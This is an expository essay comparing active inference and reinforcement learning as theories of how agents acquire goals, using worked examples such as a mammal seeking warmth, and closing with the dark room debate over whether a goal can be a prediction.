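# Active inference and reward learning as rival accounts of how agents come to have preferences

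## Two accounts of where goals come from

Active inference and reinforcement learning are two mathematical accounts of how an agent, whether an animal or a machine, comes to pursue some outcomes and avoid others. Reinforcement learning developed in computer science and psychology. A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward and learns by trial which behaviour brings the most reward over time. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, above all from the work of Karl Friston at University College London. An active inference agent holds a probability distribution over the observations it prefers, and it acts to bring its observations closer to that distribution. The two accounts share much of their mathematics, but reinforcement learning places the goal in the reward, while active inference places it in the agent's distribution over preferred observations.

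A small mammal that must keep its core temperature within a degree of 37 °C can illustrate both accounts. On a cold evening it stands in the open with a core temperature of 35 °C. It can stay where it is, creep into a burrow, or lie on a rock that still gets some sun.

### Learning values from reward

In *Active inference* (2019), Sajid, Ball and colleagues use the standard textbook definition of reinforcement learning, which is learning to map situations to actions in a way that maximizes a numerical reward signal. The situation is the state, which for the mammal includes where it is and how warm it is. Creeping into the burrow is an action. After each action the animal enters a new state and receives a reward. The mapping it learns from states to actions is its policy.

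The definition leaves open where the number comes from. For a body, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed an answer. They define the animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and a setpoint, and the reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces that drive. If the burrow warms the mammal from 35 °C to 36 °C, its drive falls from 2 to 1 and it earns a reward of 1. Cooling by a degree would cost it the same amount. (Their full formula adds up several variables, such as glucose and water as well as temperature, and bends the distance with two exponents, so that the same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal.)

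Reward is immediate. What the animal needs for choosing is value: the total future reward it can expect from a state or an action. It could learn values by waiting to see how everything turns out, but Sutton (1988) argued for a quicker way, the temporal-difference method. Someone who forecasts Saturday's weather every day of the week need not wait for Saturday to correct Monday's forecast, because Tuesday's forecast is already a better guide. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest version of the rule:

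V(S) ← V(S) + α [ R + γ V(S′) − V(S) ]

V(S) is the current estimate of the value of the state the animal is leaving, V(S′) is the estimate for the state it reaches, and R is the reward it receives on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The step size α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the mammal has learned a value of 0.8 for being cold in the open and 0.5 for being in the burrow at 36 °C. It enters the burrow and receives a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.2, the bracket equals 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.65. This is the reward prediction error: the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. The error is positive because the outcome was better than the animal expected, so the value of the old state rises by a fifth of the error, to 0.93. On the next such evening the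 error is only 0.52. Learning slows as the estimates become more accurate, and it stops when the errors average zero.

Keramati and Gutkin tested the scheme against an earlier experiment on temperature control. Ethanol injections chill laboratory animals, but when a distinctive cue preceded each daily injection, the drop in temperature gradually vanished over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could respond to the cue by warming themselves or doing nothing. The agents learned to warm themselves because this kept them nearer the setpoint and so brought a smaller penalty. The result shows that reward learning can produce anticipation, but it does not favor reward learning over active inference, whose theorists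 also set out to explain how agents anticipate the body's needs.

They also proved that, for an animal that discounts the future, collecting the most reward and staying closest to the setpoint are the same objective. The proof fails without discounting, because a large deviation followed by a full recovery yields exactly as much reward as a steady temperature, however dangerous the deviation.

### The free-energy principle and the theory built on it

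Friston's work starts from a different fact about the same animal, that its temperature is almost always near 37 °C. A reading of 25 °C is very improbable for a living mammal of this kind. Information theorists call the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, −ln P(o), its surprise, a technical term unrelated to being startled. An animal that stays alive keeps its surprise low on average, because it keeps returning to the few conditions in which animals like it live.

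The free-energy principle generalizes this to anything that keeps its form over time. Any such thing can be described as minimizing variational free energy, a computable upper bound on surprise. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) lists the derivation's assumptions. The thing and its surroundings must change through a steady drift plus random noise. The long-run probabilities of their states must stay constant. A boundary of sensing and acting states must also separate inside from outside, so that, given the boundary's state, the inside carries no further information about the outside. Under these assumptions, the inner and active states drift, on average, toward more probable conditions. Reading the inner states as beliefs about the outer ones is an extra step, and de Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not require it.

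Active inference is the theory of behaviour built on that principle, in which an agent chooses actions by inferring which ones lead to the observations it prefers. It adds several things to the principle, including an explicit model of the world, a stated set of preferences and a rule for scoring plans. One can accept either the principle or the theory without the other. A physicist might accept the mathematics of self-maintaining systems but doubt that mammals choose burrows by scoring plans. De Vries, an engineer, reaches active inference from probability theory and treats the physics as optional background.

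Friston described the free energy principle as an account of the brain in papers from 2005 and 2009, and extended it to self-organizing systems in general in 2013 and 2019. Active inference, the related theory of behaviour, developed over the same period. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) applied it to the bodily regulation that mammals need. In *Active Inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) published the version that most later work uses, in which time runs in discrete steps and the agent chooses among a finite set of plans.

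"Active Inference: A Process Theory" presents a specific, testable claim about how a system computes, which it calls a process theory to distinguish it from a general principle that any such system satisfies. It responds to the complaint that Bayesian theories of the brain seldom offer such claims. The paper proposes that a neuron's firing rate represents the probability of a state and its membrane potential represents the logarithm of that probability. It also matches parts of the calculation to brain areas, but presents this matching as tentative.

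### Perceiving: the model and variational free energy

The mammal cannot directly observe whether the burrow is warm, so active inference treats this as a hidden state, s. A draught it feels from the entrance is an observation, o. Its generative model describes, in probabilities, how hidden states change and produce observations. In this model, A holds the probability of each observation given each state, B holds the probability of each state given the previous state and the action taken, and D holds the agent's initial beliefs.

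Suppose the animal starts with a 0.5 probability that the burrow is warm. In its model, the chance of a warm draught is 0.8 if the burrow is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. When the animal feels a warm draught, Bayes' rule, the law for revising probabilities on new evidence, raises its probability that the burrow is warm to 0.8.

With two hidden states this takes one line of arithmetic. With millions, the sum over all the states that might have caused the draught becomes too long to compute, so the agent works with an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it until variational free energy, F, is as low as possible. Two ways of writing F show why that works:

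F = D_KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) ] − ln P(o)

F = D_KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s) ] − E_Q[ ln P(o|s) ]

D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. P(s|o) is the exact answer Bayes' rule would give, P(s) is the belief before the observation, and E_Q is an average weighted by the current belief. In the first line, F equals the surprise of the observation plus the error in the agent's belief. The error cannot be negative, so F is at least the surprise and equals it when the belief is exactly right. The second line uses only quantities the agent has. Its first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from P(s), and its second, accuracy, measures how well the belief explains the draught.

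The draught had a probability of 0.5, which gives a surprise of 0.69. If the mammal ignored the draught and kept its belief at 0.5, complexity would be zero, but the belief would explain the draught poorly and F would be 0.92. At the correct belief of 0.8, complexity rises to 0.19, but the explanation improves enough that F falls to 0.69, equal to the surprise.

### Scoring plans: prior preferences and expected free energy

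So far the animal has only perceived. To act, it needs a goal, which active inference expresses as a probability distribution, like everything else in the model. This distribution, called the prior preference and usually written C, is over observations, or over hidden states in some versions. For the mammal, let C assign 0.9 to feeling a temperature within range and 0.1 to feeling cold.

For bodily variables, this recasts the old idea of a setpoint, like a thermostat's. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, explains that the setpoint becomes the average of a distribution and the range compatible with life becomes its spread. Blood oxygen gets a very narrow distribution and blood pressure a wider one. *Consciousness in active inference* puts core temperature among the narrow ones and adds that the distributions can shift with context, so that an animal fleeing a predator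 tolerates a racing heart for a while. Pezzulo and colleagues start from reflexes. An overheated animal sweats until the signal from its body matches the predicted one. In their account, foraging and seeking shelter serve the same purpose over longer periods and with a richer model.

The word "prior" can be confusing here because a prior preference describes what the agent prefers, not what it predicts. A mammal stuck in snow can correctly predict that it will be cold in ten minutes while its prior preference stays at 37 °C. Theorists disagree about how the preference relates to the generative model. Friston and colleagues write that it completes the model. *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025) treats it as a separate distribution that the agent simply has. De Vries multiplies a predictive model by a preference and calls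 the product the generative model. For scoring plans, these approaches differ mostly in how they organize the same terms.

A plan, in this literature, is a policy, and the word clashes with its use in reinforcement learning. There a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. In active inference it is a sequence of actions, such as "burrow, then stay". Each policy π gets a score, its expected free energy G(π), and lower is better. There are again two ways to write it:

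G(π) = − E[ D_KL( Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π) ) ] − E[ ln P(o|C) ]

G(π) = D_KL[ Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C) ] + E[ H( P(o|s) ) ]

Q(s|π) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state if it follows the policy, and Q(s|o,π) is what it would believe after also seeing the outcome. The average distance between them is the policy's epistemic value, which measures how much the agent expects to learn. P(o|C) is the probability the prior preference gives to an outcome, and the average of its logarithm is the pragmatic value, which measures how far the policy is expected to satisfy the preference. The second line splits the same total into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between predicted and preferred observations. Ambiguity uses H, the entropy or spread of a distribution, to measure how unclear the observations would be even to an agent that knew the hidden state.

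After the draught that evening, the mammal gives the burrow a 0.8 chance of being warm, and going in will show whether it is. The rock also offers a 0.8 chance of warmth, but that depends on passing clouds, which the animal's model treats as pure chance, and lying on the rock reveals nothing about the burrow. If the mammal stays in the open, it will certainly remain cold.

| Policy | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | G | Chosen (precision 1) | Chosen (precision 4) |
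|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the burrow | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 58% | 88% |
| Lie on the rock | −0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 35% | 12% |
| Stay in the open | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 6% | under 1% |

The burrow and the rock are equally likely to make the animal warm, so their pragmatic values are equal. The animal chooses the burrow because it would learn something by going in. An agent that cared only about the next reward would be indifferent between them.

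The last two columns show how scores become choices. The agent picks a policy at random, with each policy's probability proportional to exp(−G × precision), where precision is the agent's confidence in its own ranking of the policies. It picks the rock about a third of the time at precision 1 but seldom at precision 4. In the 2017 theory, the agent infers its precision as it goes, and Friston and colleagues proposed that dopamine signals that estimate.

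The mammal enters the burrow, and its temperature comes into range. From this observation it concludes that the burrow is warm, then repeats the cycle of updating its beliefs, scoring every policy and acting. When policies are several steps long, van Oostrum and colleagues explain, the agent carries out only the first action of the sequence it has drawn and discards the rest. Longer policies also let an agent gather information before it seeks a reward. In their worked example, a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze can go straight to an arm, which it then cannot leave, or first visit a spot where a cue shows which arm holds the reward.

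Learning adjusts the model itself more slowly than this cycle, largely by counting. If the mammal's initial probability of 0.5 represented five warm evenings and five cold ones, a warm evening tonight makes it six warm in eleven, and tomorrow the mammal starts from about 0.55.

Whether these scores favour curiosity depends on how G is defined. Sajid and colleagues note that the general argument for minimizing a free energy of the future does not determine the formula for G, and that Millidge and co-workers proposed an alternative without the ambiguity term, whose agents do not seek information. Sajid and colleagues keep the term because they want curious agents. De Vries derives G from ordinary free-energy minimization, but only after adding prior beliefs that favour informative states. So information-seeking in active inference is a modelling choice that does not follow from the free-energy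 principle alone.

### A signal to learn from, or a distribution to match

Suppose two animals, a reward learner and an active inference agent, both shelter in a burrow on a cold night. A reward signal raises the reward learner's estimate of how good it is to be in the burrow, and such learned values steer its behaviour. The active inference animal revises its beliefs about what burrows are like, but its preference for a body temperature of 37 °C stays the same. It has this preference from the start, as a probability distribution, and works out the value of each plan when needed.

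Sajid and colleagues treat reward as just another observation, which an agent may prefer strongly, weakly or not at all. They describe how rewarding an outcome is as "a feature of the creature seeing the observation", whereas reinforcement learning usually treats it as something the environment provides. To illustrate the problem with external rewards, they ask whether an agent controlling a thermostat should be rewarded for turning on the heating only in winter. But the example counts only against rewarding the wrong thing, since a designer could avoid the problem by rewarding a comfortable room in any season. Keramati and Gutkin's drive already does this for the body by tying reward to its temperature.

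Both accounts also take the agent's goals as given, as a setpoint in Keramati and Gutkin and a preference distribution in van Oostrum and colleagues. Neither explains why body temperature, for example, should be kept near 37°C. Evolution presumably set that value for animals, but somebody has to specify a machine's goals. De Vries counts it as an advantage that active inference has no hand-designed reward function, yet in his own set-up the practitioner specifies the preference model, so at least part of the design work has just moved there. Sajid and colleagues do allow an agent to learn its preferences from the outcomes it finds it can achieve.

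One can translate between the two accounts. Friston and colleagues define preferences through utilities, making the probability of an outcome proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. The mammal's nine-to-one preference for warmth therefore equals a utility gap of about 2.2 between warm and cold, and one can call that gap a reward. Sajid and colleagues grant that the distinction is false in this sense, but they insist that matching a distribution differs from maximizing a sum. A maximizer tries to spend all its time in the best state, while a matcher visits outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

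In the mammal example, matching a preference differs from maximizing it, but the difference depends on how narrow the preference is. Lower scores are better. Returning to the burrow scores 0.04 when the animal is unsure whether it is warm and 0.11 once the animal knows that it is. The doubtful burrow scores better because a preference of 0.9 for warmth allows for an occasional cold night, and because the animal can learn something by going there. If the preference is raised to 0.999, which suits a variable that kills the animal when it strays, the order reverses, with the known burrow scoring 0.001 and the doubtful one 0.88. With a preference that narrow, the matcher behaves much like a maximizer.

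## Mathematical results on when the two accounts agree

The mammal with a preference of 0.999 for warmth chose its burrow much as a reward maximizer would, unlike the mammal with a preference of 0.9. Theorists have worked out how general this pattern is. Most of their proofs use a formula that converts any reward into a preference.

### From rewards to preferences and back

Suppose a designer has written down a reward R(s) for every state s. The exponential rule that Friston and colleagues apply to utilities turns it into a prior preference, with one added number, β:

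C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The sum over all states makes the probabilities add up to one. β is an inverse temperature, a term from physics. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, describe it as a measure of how motivated the agent is to occupy the most rewarding states. If food has a reward of 1 and no food has a reward of 0, the agent prefers food with probability 0.8 when β is 1.39 and 0.993 when β is 5. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward. Da Costa and colleagues call this the zero-temperature limit, and their main theorems hold only there.

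Taking logarithms reverses the conversion: R(s) = ln C(s)/β, plus any constant. The constant doesn't affect a choice among plans of the same length, because it adds the same amount to each. The preferences determine only the product of β and the scale of the reward. For example, if there are two states and one has a reward of 0, a preference of 0.8 for the other fits a reward of 1 with β at 1.39 or a reward of 1.39 with β at 1. A state with a preferred probability of zero has a reward of minus infinity, so the agent avoids it no matter how much reward it gives up elsewhere. The conversion also works for whole sequences of states, since rewards add up over time and the corresponding probabilities multiply.

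None of this settles how the agent behaves, which depends on what it does with the preference once it has one.

### Matching and maximizing

Suppose an agent has a preference of 0.8 for food and 0.2 for no food, and it has two options. Option A always gives food, while option B gives food 80% of the time.

Suppose an agent's preferred distribution C gives food a probability of 0.8 and no food a probability of 0.2. Option A always gives food, and option B gives food with probability 0.8. An agent that maximizes expected log preference is doing ordinary reward maximization with ln C as the reward. It scores A at ln 0.8 = −0.22 and B at 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, so it picks A. An agent that minimizes the KL divergence from C picks B, which matches C exactly and so has a divergence of 0. A has a divergence of 0.22 because it gives food more often than C does.

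The two scores differ by a single term:

D_KL[ Q ‖ C ] = − E_Q[ ln C ] − H(Q)

Q is the distribution of outcomes an option produces, and H(Q) is its entropy, or spread. The matching agent treats spread as a benefit. H(Q) is 0 for option A and 0.50 for option B.

This benefit has a fixed size, so a strong enough preference for food outweighs it. An agent that picks option B misses its food one time in five. At a preference of 0.8, each missed meal is a loss of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the average loss is 0.28, which is less than the benefit of 0.50. The average loss reaches 0.50 when each missed meal is a loss of 2.5, which corresponds to a preference of about 0.92. Above that preference, both agents pick A.

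A matching agent does not want to go hungry for its own sake. Sure hunger has a divergence of 1.61, the worst score of all, so the agent ranks an 80% chance of food above both certainties. Variety can also enter through the noisy choice rule of the 2017 theory. An agent with a precision of 1 that must choose between sure food and sure hunger picks food 80% of the time, exactly its preferred probability. An observer who sees 80% food therefore cannot tell at once whether the agent likes variety or merely chooses noisily. Higher precision removes the noise but leaves the liking for option B intact. (Whether people have such a taste for varied outcomes is a matter for choice experiments.)

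Outside active inference, control engineers use the KL formula under the name KL control, and companies that train language models by reward add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to its starting point.

### When active inference maximizes reward

Da Costa and colleagues begin with an agent that sees the true state of its world, knows how each action changes that state and knows the reward of every state. Because its observations are unambiguous, its expected free energy is the KL divergence between predicted and preferred states. They judge the agent by Bellman optimality, which it achieves if no other way of acting would earn it more expected reward from any state at any time.

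For a decision one step ahead, active inference meets the benchmark in the zero-temperature limit. The proof resembles the food example, where the divergence of option B grows without bound as the preferred probability of hunger falls to zero, so the agent chooses option A. If two actions earn the same expected reward, the agent takes the one that leads to more varied future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

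For longer horizons the standard scheme fails, even in the limit. For example, a forager at a fork can go left or right. The left path leads with equal probability to a red box, which opens with a push, or a blue box, which opens with a pull. Either box always gives food once opened. The right path leads to a bush that bears food 60% of the time. The best course is to go left, see which box is there, and push or pull accordingly.

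A standard active inference agent scores fixed sequences of actions. "Left, then push" and "left, then pull" each get food half the time. Both score worse than the bush, so the agent goes right. It replans at every step, so it would push correctly if someone carried it to the red box, but it does not take this replanning into account when it chooses the path.

Backward induction, the classic method for such problems, starts from the last decision. It first works out the best action at each box, finds that either box is worth a guaranteed meal, and then compares the paths. Sophisticated inference, a newer version of active inference, is also recursive. It scores an action by adding its immediate divergence to the expected score of the best action that could follow. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the zero-temperature limit this scheme coincides with backward induction and is Bellman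 optimal over any finite horizon. Such planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step, and reinforcement learning methods that plan with a model have the same problem.

When the agent cannot see the state directly, the guarantees still hold, provided that its beliefs about the state are exactly those given by Bayes' rule. The published version of sophisticated inference uses approximate beliefs, as most practical agents do, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still expect the recursive scheme to do far better than the standard one on most reward tasks.

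The proofs also leave out learning. An agent that must learn which states produce food credits each meal to the state it believes it is in. If it mistakes a red box for a blue one, it credits the meal to the wrong state, and its model gets worse with experience.

### What an information bonus buys

A reward-driven agent that plans properly seeks information whenever it will help the agent earn more reward later, although active inference theorists often present curiosity as an advantage over reward learning. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) measures active inference against this agent, which is Bayes optimal.

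Van Oostrum and colleagues illustrate the relation between the two accounts with a T-shaped maze. Food is equally likely to lie in either arm, so an animal that goes straight to one eats half the time. If it first looks at a cue that shows where the food is, it always eats, so the Bayes optimal agent values the cue at half a meal. A naive agent that scores fixed sequences gives the cue no value, because "cue, then left arm" succeeds half the time, just as "left arm" does. An agent that minimizes expected free energy also scores fixed sequences, but it adds a bonus for the cue's epistemic value, here ln 2, or about 0.69. It therefore goes to the cue first and eats every time.

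Wei proves a general version. All three agents know how the world works, update their beliefs as they go and value outcomes identically. Call the shortfall in total reward, compared with the Bayes optimal agent, the gap. Wei's ceilings on the gap are

naive agent: E + (K+1)·γR_max·I / (1−γ)²

expected free energy agent: the same, minus (K+1)·I / (1−γ)

Here I is the average information gain per step under the optimal agent, R_max is the largest possible absolute reward and γ is the discount factor. K limits how much the agents' experiences can differ from the optimal agent's, and E covers the remaining error in their choices. With γ at 0.9 and R_max at 1, the information term falls by one ninth, from 90(K+1)I to 80(K+1)I. With γ at 0.99, it falls by about 1%.

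That improvement is modest and rests on strong assumptions. Wei assumes that the information gain is at least 2 nats in every situation the agents meet. A yes-or-no cue can supply at most 0.69, and reaching 2 takes at least eight possible observations, so the theorem does not cover the T-maze. Wei also assumes that, by one measure, the bonus leaves the agent's choices no further from the optimal agent's than the naive agent's are. Even then, the theorem lowers only the upper bound on the gap, so the gap itself may not shrink. The result is best read as an explanation of how the bonus partly makes up for planning that ignores future observations.

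On that reading, an agent that plans well should not need the bonus for information. Wei reaches the same conclusion about sophisticated inference, whose recursive planning already values information correctly for its effect on future reward. The bonus adds to that value, so the agent may collect information even when this harms its performance on the task.

An agent that minimizes expected free energy may give up food for useless information. Suppose one place offers certain food, while another offers food half the time and also reveals the result of a coin flip that has nothing to do with food. With a preference of 0.8 for food, the two places have the same expected free energy, 0.22, so the agent would give up as much as half its chance of a meal to learn the result of the flip. With a preference of 0.99, it would give up at most about 15%. This amount falls towards zero as β grows, so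 a sharp enough preference restores the agreement with reward maximization.

### Where the goal enters the model

Control as inference, the branch of reinforcement learning closest to active inference, also treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. It adds an artificial yes-or-no variable to each step, indicating whether that step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward, with rewards shifted so that none exceeds zero. The agent then infers which actions it would probably have taken, given that every step was optimal. An active inference agent doesn't need this variable because its goal is already a distribution over observations.

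Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare the two theories term by term and find three differences between their standard versions. Control as inference learns a rule that gives an action for every state, while active inference scores fixed sequences of actions. Control as inference also assumes that the agent sees the true state, while active inference allows hidden states. Rewriting each theory in the other's form removes these two differences but not the third, which is where each theory places the goal.

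That placement changes how the agents explore. Epistemic value leads an active inference agent to situations where it can learn something. Control as inference encourages exploration only by rewarding randomness in the agent's actions, so the agent explores by chance. Millidge and colleagues extend control as inference to hidden states, which adds an ambiguity term that steers the agent away from noisy observations. This is still a weaker drive than curiosity, because an agent can avoid noise completely by observing something it already knows.

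If both agents assign the same values to outcomes and correctly predict the consequences of their plans, the extended score and the expected free energy differ only by the entropy of the predicted observations. This entropy also separated the matching agent from the maximizing one in the food example.

The preference in active inference normally attaches to observations themselves. Millidge and colleagues also show that if it attaches instead to the probability of observations given the state, the objective becomes identical to that of control as inference. When the agent can see the true state, standard active inference reduces to KL control. Their broader criticism is that active inference mixes the agent's goals into its model of the world, whereas control as inference keeps the goal separate from an accurate model. This criticism applies less to versions that store the preference as a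 separate distribution, as van Oostrum and colleagues do.

### Which expected free energy?

All these comparisons depend on a formula for expected free energy, and theorists disagree about that formula. The traditional argument for it is that creatures that persist minimize free energy, so such a creature can only consistently believe that its own plans will minimize free energy in the future. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents the standard view that the resulting behaviour is optimal both as decision-making and as experimental design.

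Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that the argument does not lead to the usual formula. Carrying variational free energy forward in time gives what they call the free energy of the future. It differs from expected free energy in one place:

free energy of the future = E[ ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o,s) ]

expected free energy = E[ ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o,s) ]

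P̃ is the agent's model with its preferences built in. The first formula uses the belief the agent will hold after the observation, and the second uses the belief it holds before. Information gain increases the first quantity, as complexity increases free energy in perception, so extending free energy into the future this way gives the agent no reason to explore. The second quantity, expected free energy, equals the first minus the expected information gain, so it favours exploration. But it is no longer an upper bound on surprise, a property that made variational free energy useful.

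Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. Once an observation arrives, this divergence becomes ordinary variational free energy, so the agent can use one objective for both perception and planning.

The choice of formula affects behaviour, as a variation on the food example shows. Option B now comes in two forms. One is a box that has an 80% chance of already containing food, and opening it reveals whether it does. The other is a dispenser that releases food at random 80% of the time, and the agent knows exactly how it works. The agent cares only about food, with the same preference of 0.8, and its beliefs are exact. Lower scores are better.

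| Objective | Certain food | Box | Dispenser | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Certain food |
| Expected free energy | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 | Box |
| Divergence from the desired future | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | Box or dispenser |

Under these assumptions, the free energy of the future reduces to negative expected log preference, so an agent that minimizes it behaves as a reward maximizer. An agent with the standard formula favors varied outcomes only when they resolve a hidden fact. The third agent favors them whatever their source, so it is the matching agent in the strict sense. A standard active inference agent behaves like it only when all the randomness comes from hidden states.

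In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues examine a different ambiguity, whether preferences belong to states or to observations. They try to derive four formulas that the literature treats as equivalent from one definition. All four follow from a definition based on preferred observations, but nobody has rigorously justified that definition. A definition based on preferred states does have a justification, but only two of the formulas follow from it.

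Champion and colleagues use a small example to show why the two starting points conflict. Suppose a forager finds food 60% of the time in a good patch and 40% of the time in a bad one. No mixture of patches can yield food more than 60% of the time, so no valid preference over patches corresponds to a preference of 0.8 for food. Solving the equation gives the good patch a "probability" of 2 and the bad patch −1. Champion and colleagues stress that working agents avoid this problem by using one kind of preference or the other. The problem arises when a theorist assumes that results for one kind also hold for the other.

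Kenny (2025) argues more radically, in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, that active inference does not need expected free energy at all. Kenny traces the usual formula to two approximations. One treats the agent's belief after an observation as equal to its belief before, which, taken literally, would make the information gain zero. Without the approximations, expected free energy becomes the divergence between predicted and preferred states plus the entropy of the predicted observations. Kenny uses the divergence alone as the criterion for both perception and action. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) keeps the standard quantity but objects to the special search procedures that agents use to minimize it, arguing that a theory that derives everything from free-energy minimization should obtain plans by inference too. De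 Vries's derivation, which adds beliefs in favour of informative states, has the same aim.

Champion and colleagues also report a defence from physics, in which Friston and co-workers recover the usual formulas for systems with almost no random fluctuation, where each observation reveals the state exactly. But ambiguity disappears in such systems, and the ambiguity term is much of what makes expected free energy distinctive. Wei notes that a related derivation also assumes that future actions and future observations have equal entropy, and calls it an open question whether real environments satisfy this. So far, every derivation of the standard formula from the free-energy principle needs some extra assumption, so the formula has to be justified by the behaviour it produces.

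### What is real and what is notation

Two agents can fairly be said to differ only in notation if a single reward on outcomes would reproduce the choices of both. By this test, writing a goal as a reward or as a log preference is only a difference in notation. So is choosing between action sequences or between rules that give an action for every state, provided that the sequences can depend on what the agent sees along the way.

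No reward on outcomes can produce the matching agent's preference for option B, an 80% chance of food. The value of that gamble is a weighted average of the rewards for food and hunger, so it cannot exceed both, but the agent ranks the gamble above both certain food and certain hunger. The same is true of an agent that gives up food to learn about an irrelevant coin: no reward on outcomes can produce that choice.

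These differences in behaviour are real, but they do not cleanly separate active inference from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning researchers have built agents with rewards for varied actions or for more certain beliefs, and Wei cites a family of methods that define the reward directly on the agent's beliefs. The mathematical distinction is between agents that score outcomes and agents that score whole probability distributions, and each field has some of both. Da Costa and colleagues connect the two fields starting from active inference. Removing ambiguity from expected free energy leaves KL control, and then removing the value of information leaves expected utility.

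Even when an agent does score outcomes, its choices don't fully determine its rewards and beliefs. The statistician Abraham Wald published the basis of the complete class theorem in 1947. The theorem concerns admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Under suitable technical conditions, every admissible rule is the best one on average for some prior belief about the states, or is a limit of such rules. Anyone who avoids plainly inferior choices therefore acts like a Bayesian with some prior. Wei takes the theorem as a hint that rewards and beliefs can substitute for each other, and states it for any reward function and any choices, but it covers only admissible choices. For an agent that gets its reward from food and knows the odds, option B is plainly inferior to option A, and no prior makes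 B the best choice.

Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice. A forager can dig in the valley, where it finds food only if rain has fallen, or on the hill, where it finds food only if the ground is dry. If it digs in the valley, it may think that rain has an 80% chance and value the two meals equally, or it may give rain a 50% chance but value a meal in wet weather four times as much. In both cases the valley has four times the expected utility of the hill. In general, multiplying the probability of each state by any positive weight and dividing the utilities in that state by the same weight leaves every choice unchanged.

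Showing the forager new evidence does not distinguish the two explanations. If it sees a puddle, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor in both, so they still predict the same choices. To tell them apart, an observer has to fix either the beliefs or the utilities using information other than the choices. Giving the forager something equally valuable in wet and dry weather would fix the utilities, but choices alone cannot establish that it is equally valuable.

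Active inference models express goals as priors, so this underdetermination makes a good fit to choices only weak evidence that an agent stores its goals that way. How far this limits tests of the theory is disputed. A prior preference also differs from Wald's prior, which is a belief about what is true. Wald's theorem guarantees that some belief can rationalize the forager's digging, but it gives no reason to think that wanting food is a kind of belief.

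## Arguments over whether a goal can be a prediction

Some leading proponents of active inference hold that a desire, such as wanting food, is a kind of belief. Clark (2020), in *Beyond Desire? Agency, Choice, and the Predictive Mind*, argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs and that a single construct serves as both belief and desire. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Both papers defend predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to reduce the errors. An agent can remove an error by changing the prediction to fit the world, or by acting until the world fits the prediction. On this view, thirsty people drink because they predict that they are drinking, and drinking removes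 the error.

Many philosophers of action follow David Hume in treating beliefs and desires as separate states. A belief that does not match the world ought to change, whereas an unsatisfied desire gives the person a reason to change the world.

### The dark room

If animals act only to minimize surprise, they ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there, because almost nowhere is more predictable. Instead, they play and explore. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

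Friston answers that surprise depends on the model that assigns the probabilities. An unchanging dark room has zero entropy, but an animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 every moment it spends there. In a meadow that shows four scenes equally often, the same animal's average surprise is about 1.4 if its model gives each scene a probability of 0.25. The meadow is less regular than the room but less surprising to this animal, so the animal leaves the room. A cave-dwelling animal, whose model is adapted to darkness, would stay.

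Thornton objects that this answer fits any behaviour once the model is free to vary. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium. All of them minimize surprise, and all see a pink blob in the corner of the picture. The first moves about to get a sharper view of the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier. The second expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects every surface to have texture, so it wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would keep only the robot with the lowest average free energy for its environment. Clark doubts that this singles out one robot, since many species share a wood and all avoid surprise well enough to live there.

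Friston, Thornton and Clark explain why an animal that minimizes surprise need not seek the dark, but their explanation depends on the animal's model, and they disagree about how far the principle of minimizing surprise determines that model. According to Sims (2017) in *The Problems with Prediction*, the more broadly theorists apply the principle, the more easily they can specify where an animal will go instead of the dark room, but the harder it becomes to explain how the animal's mechanisms get it there.

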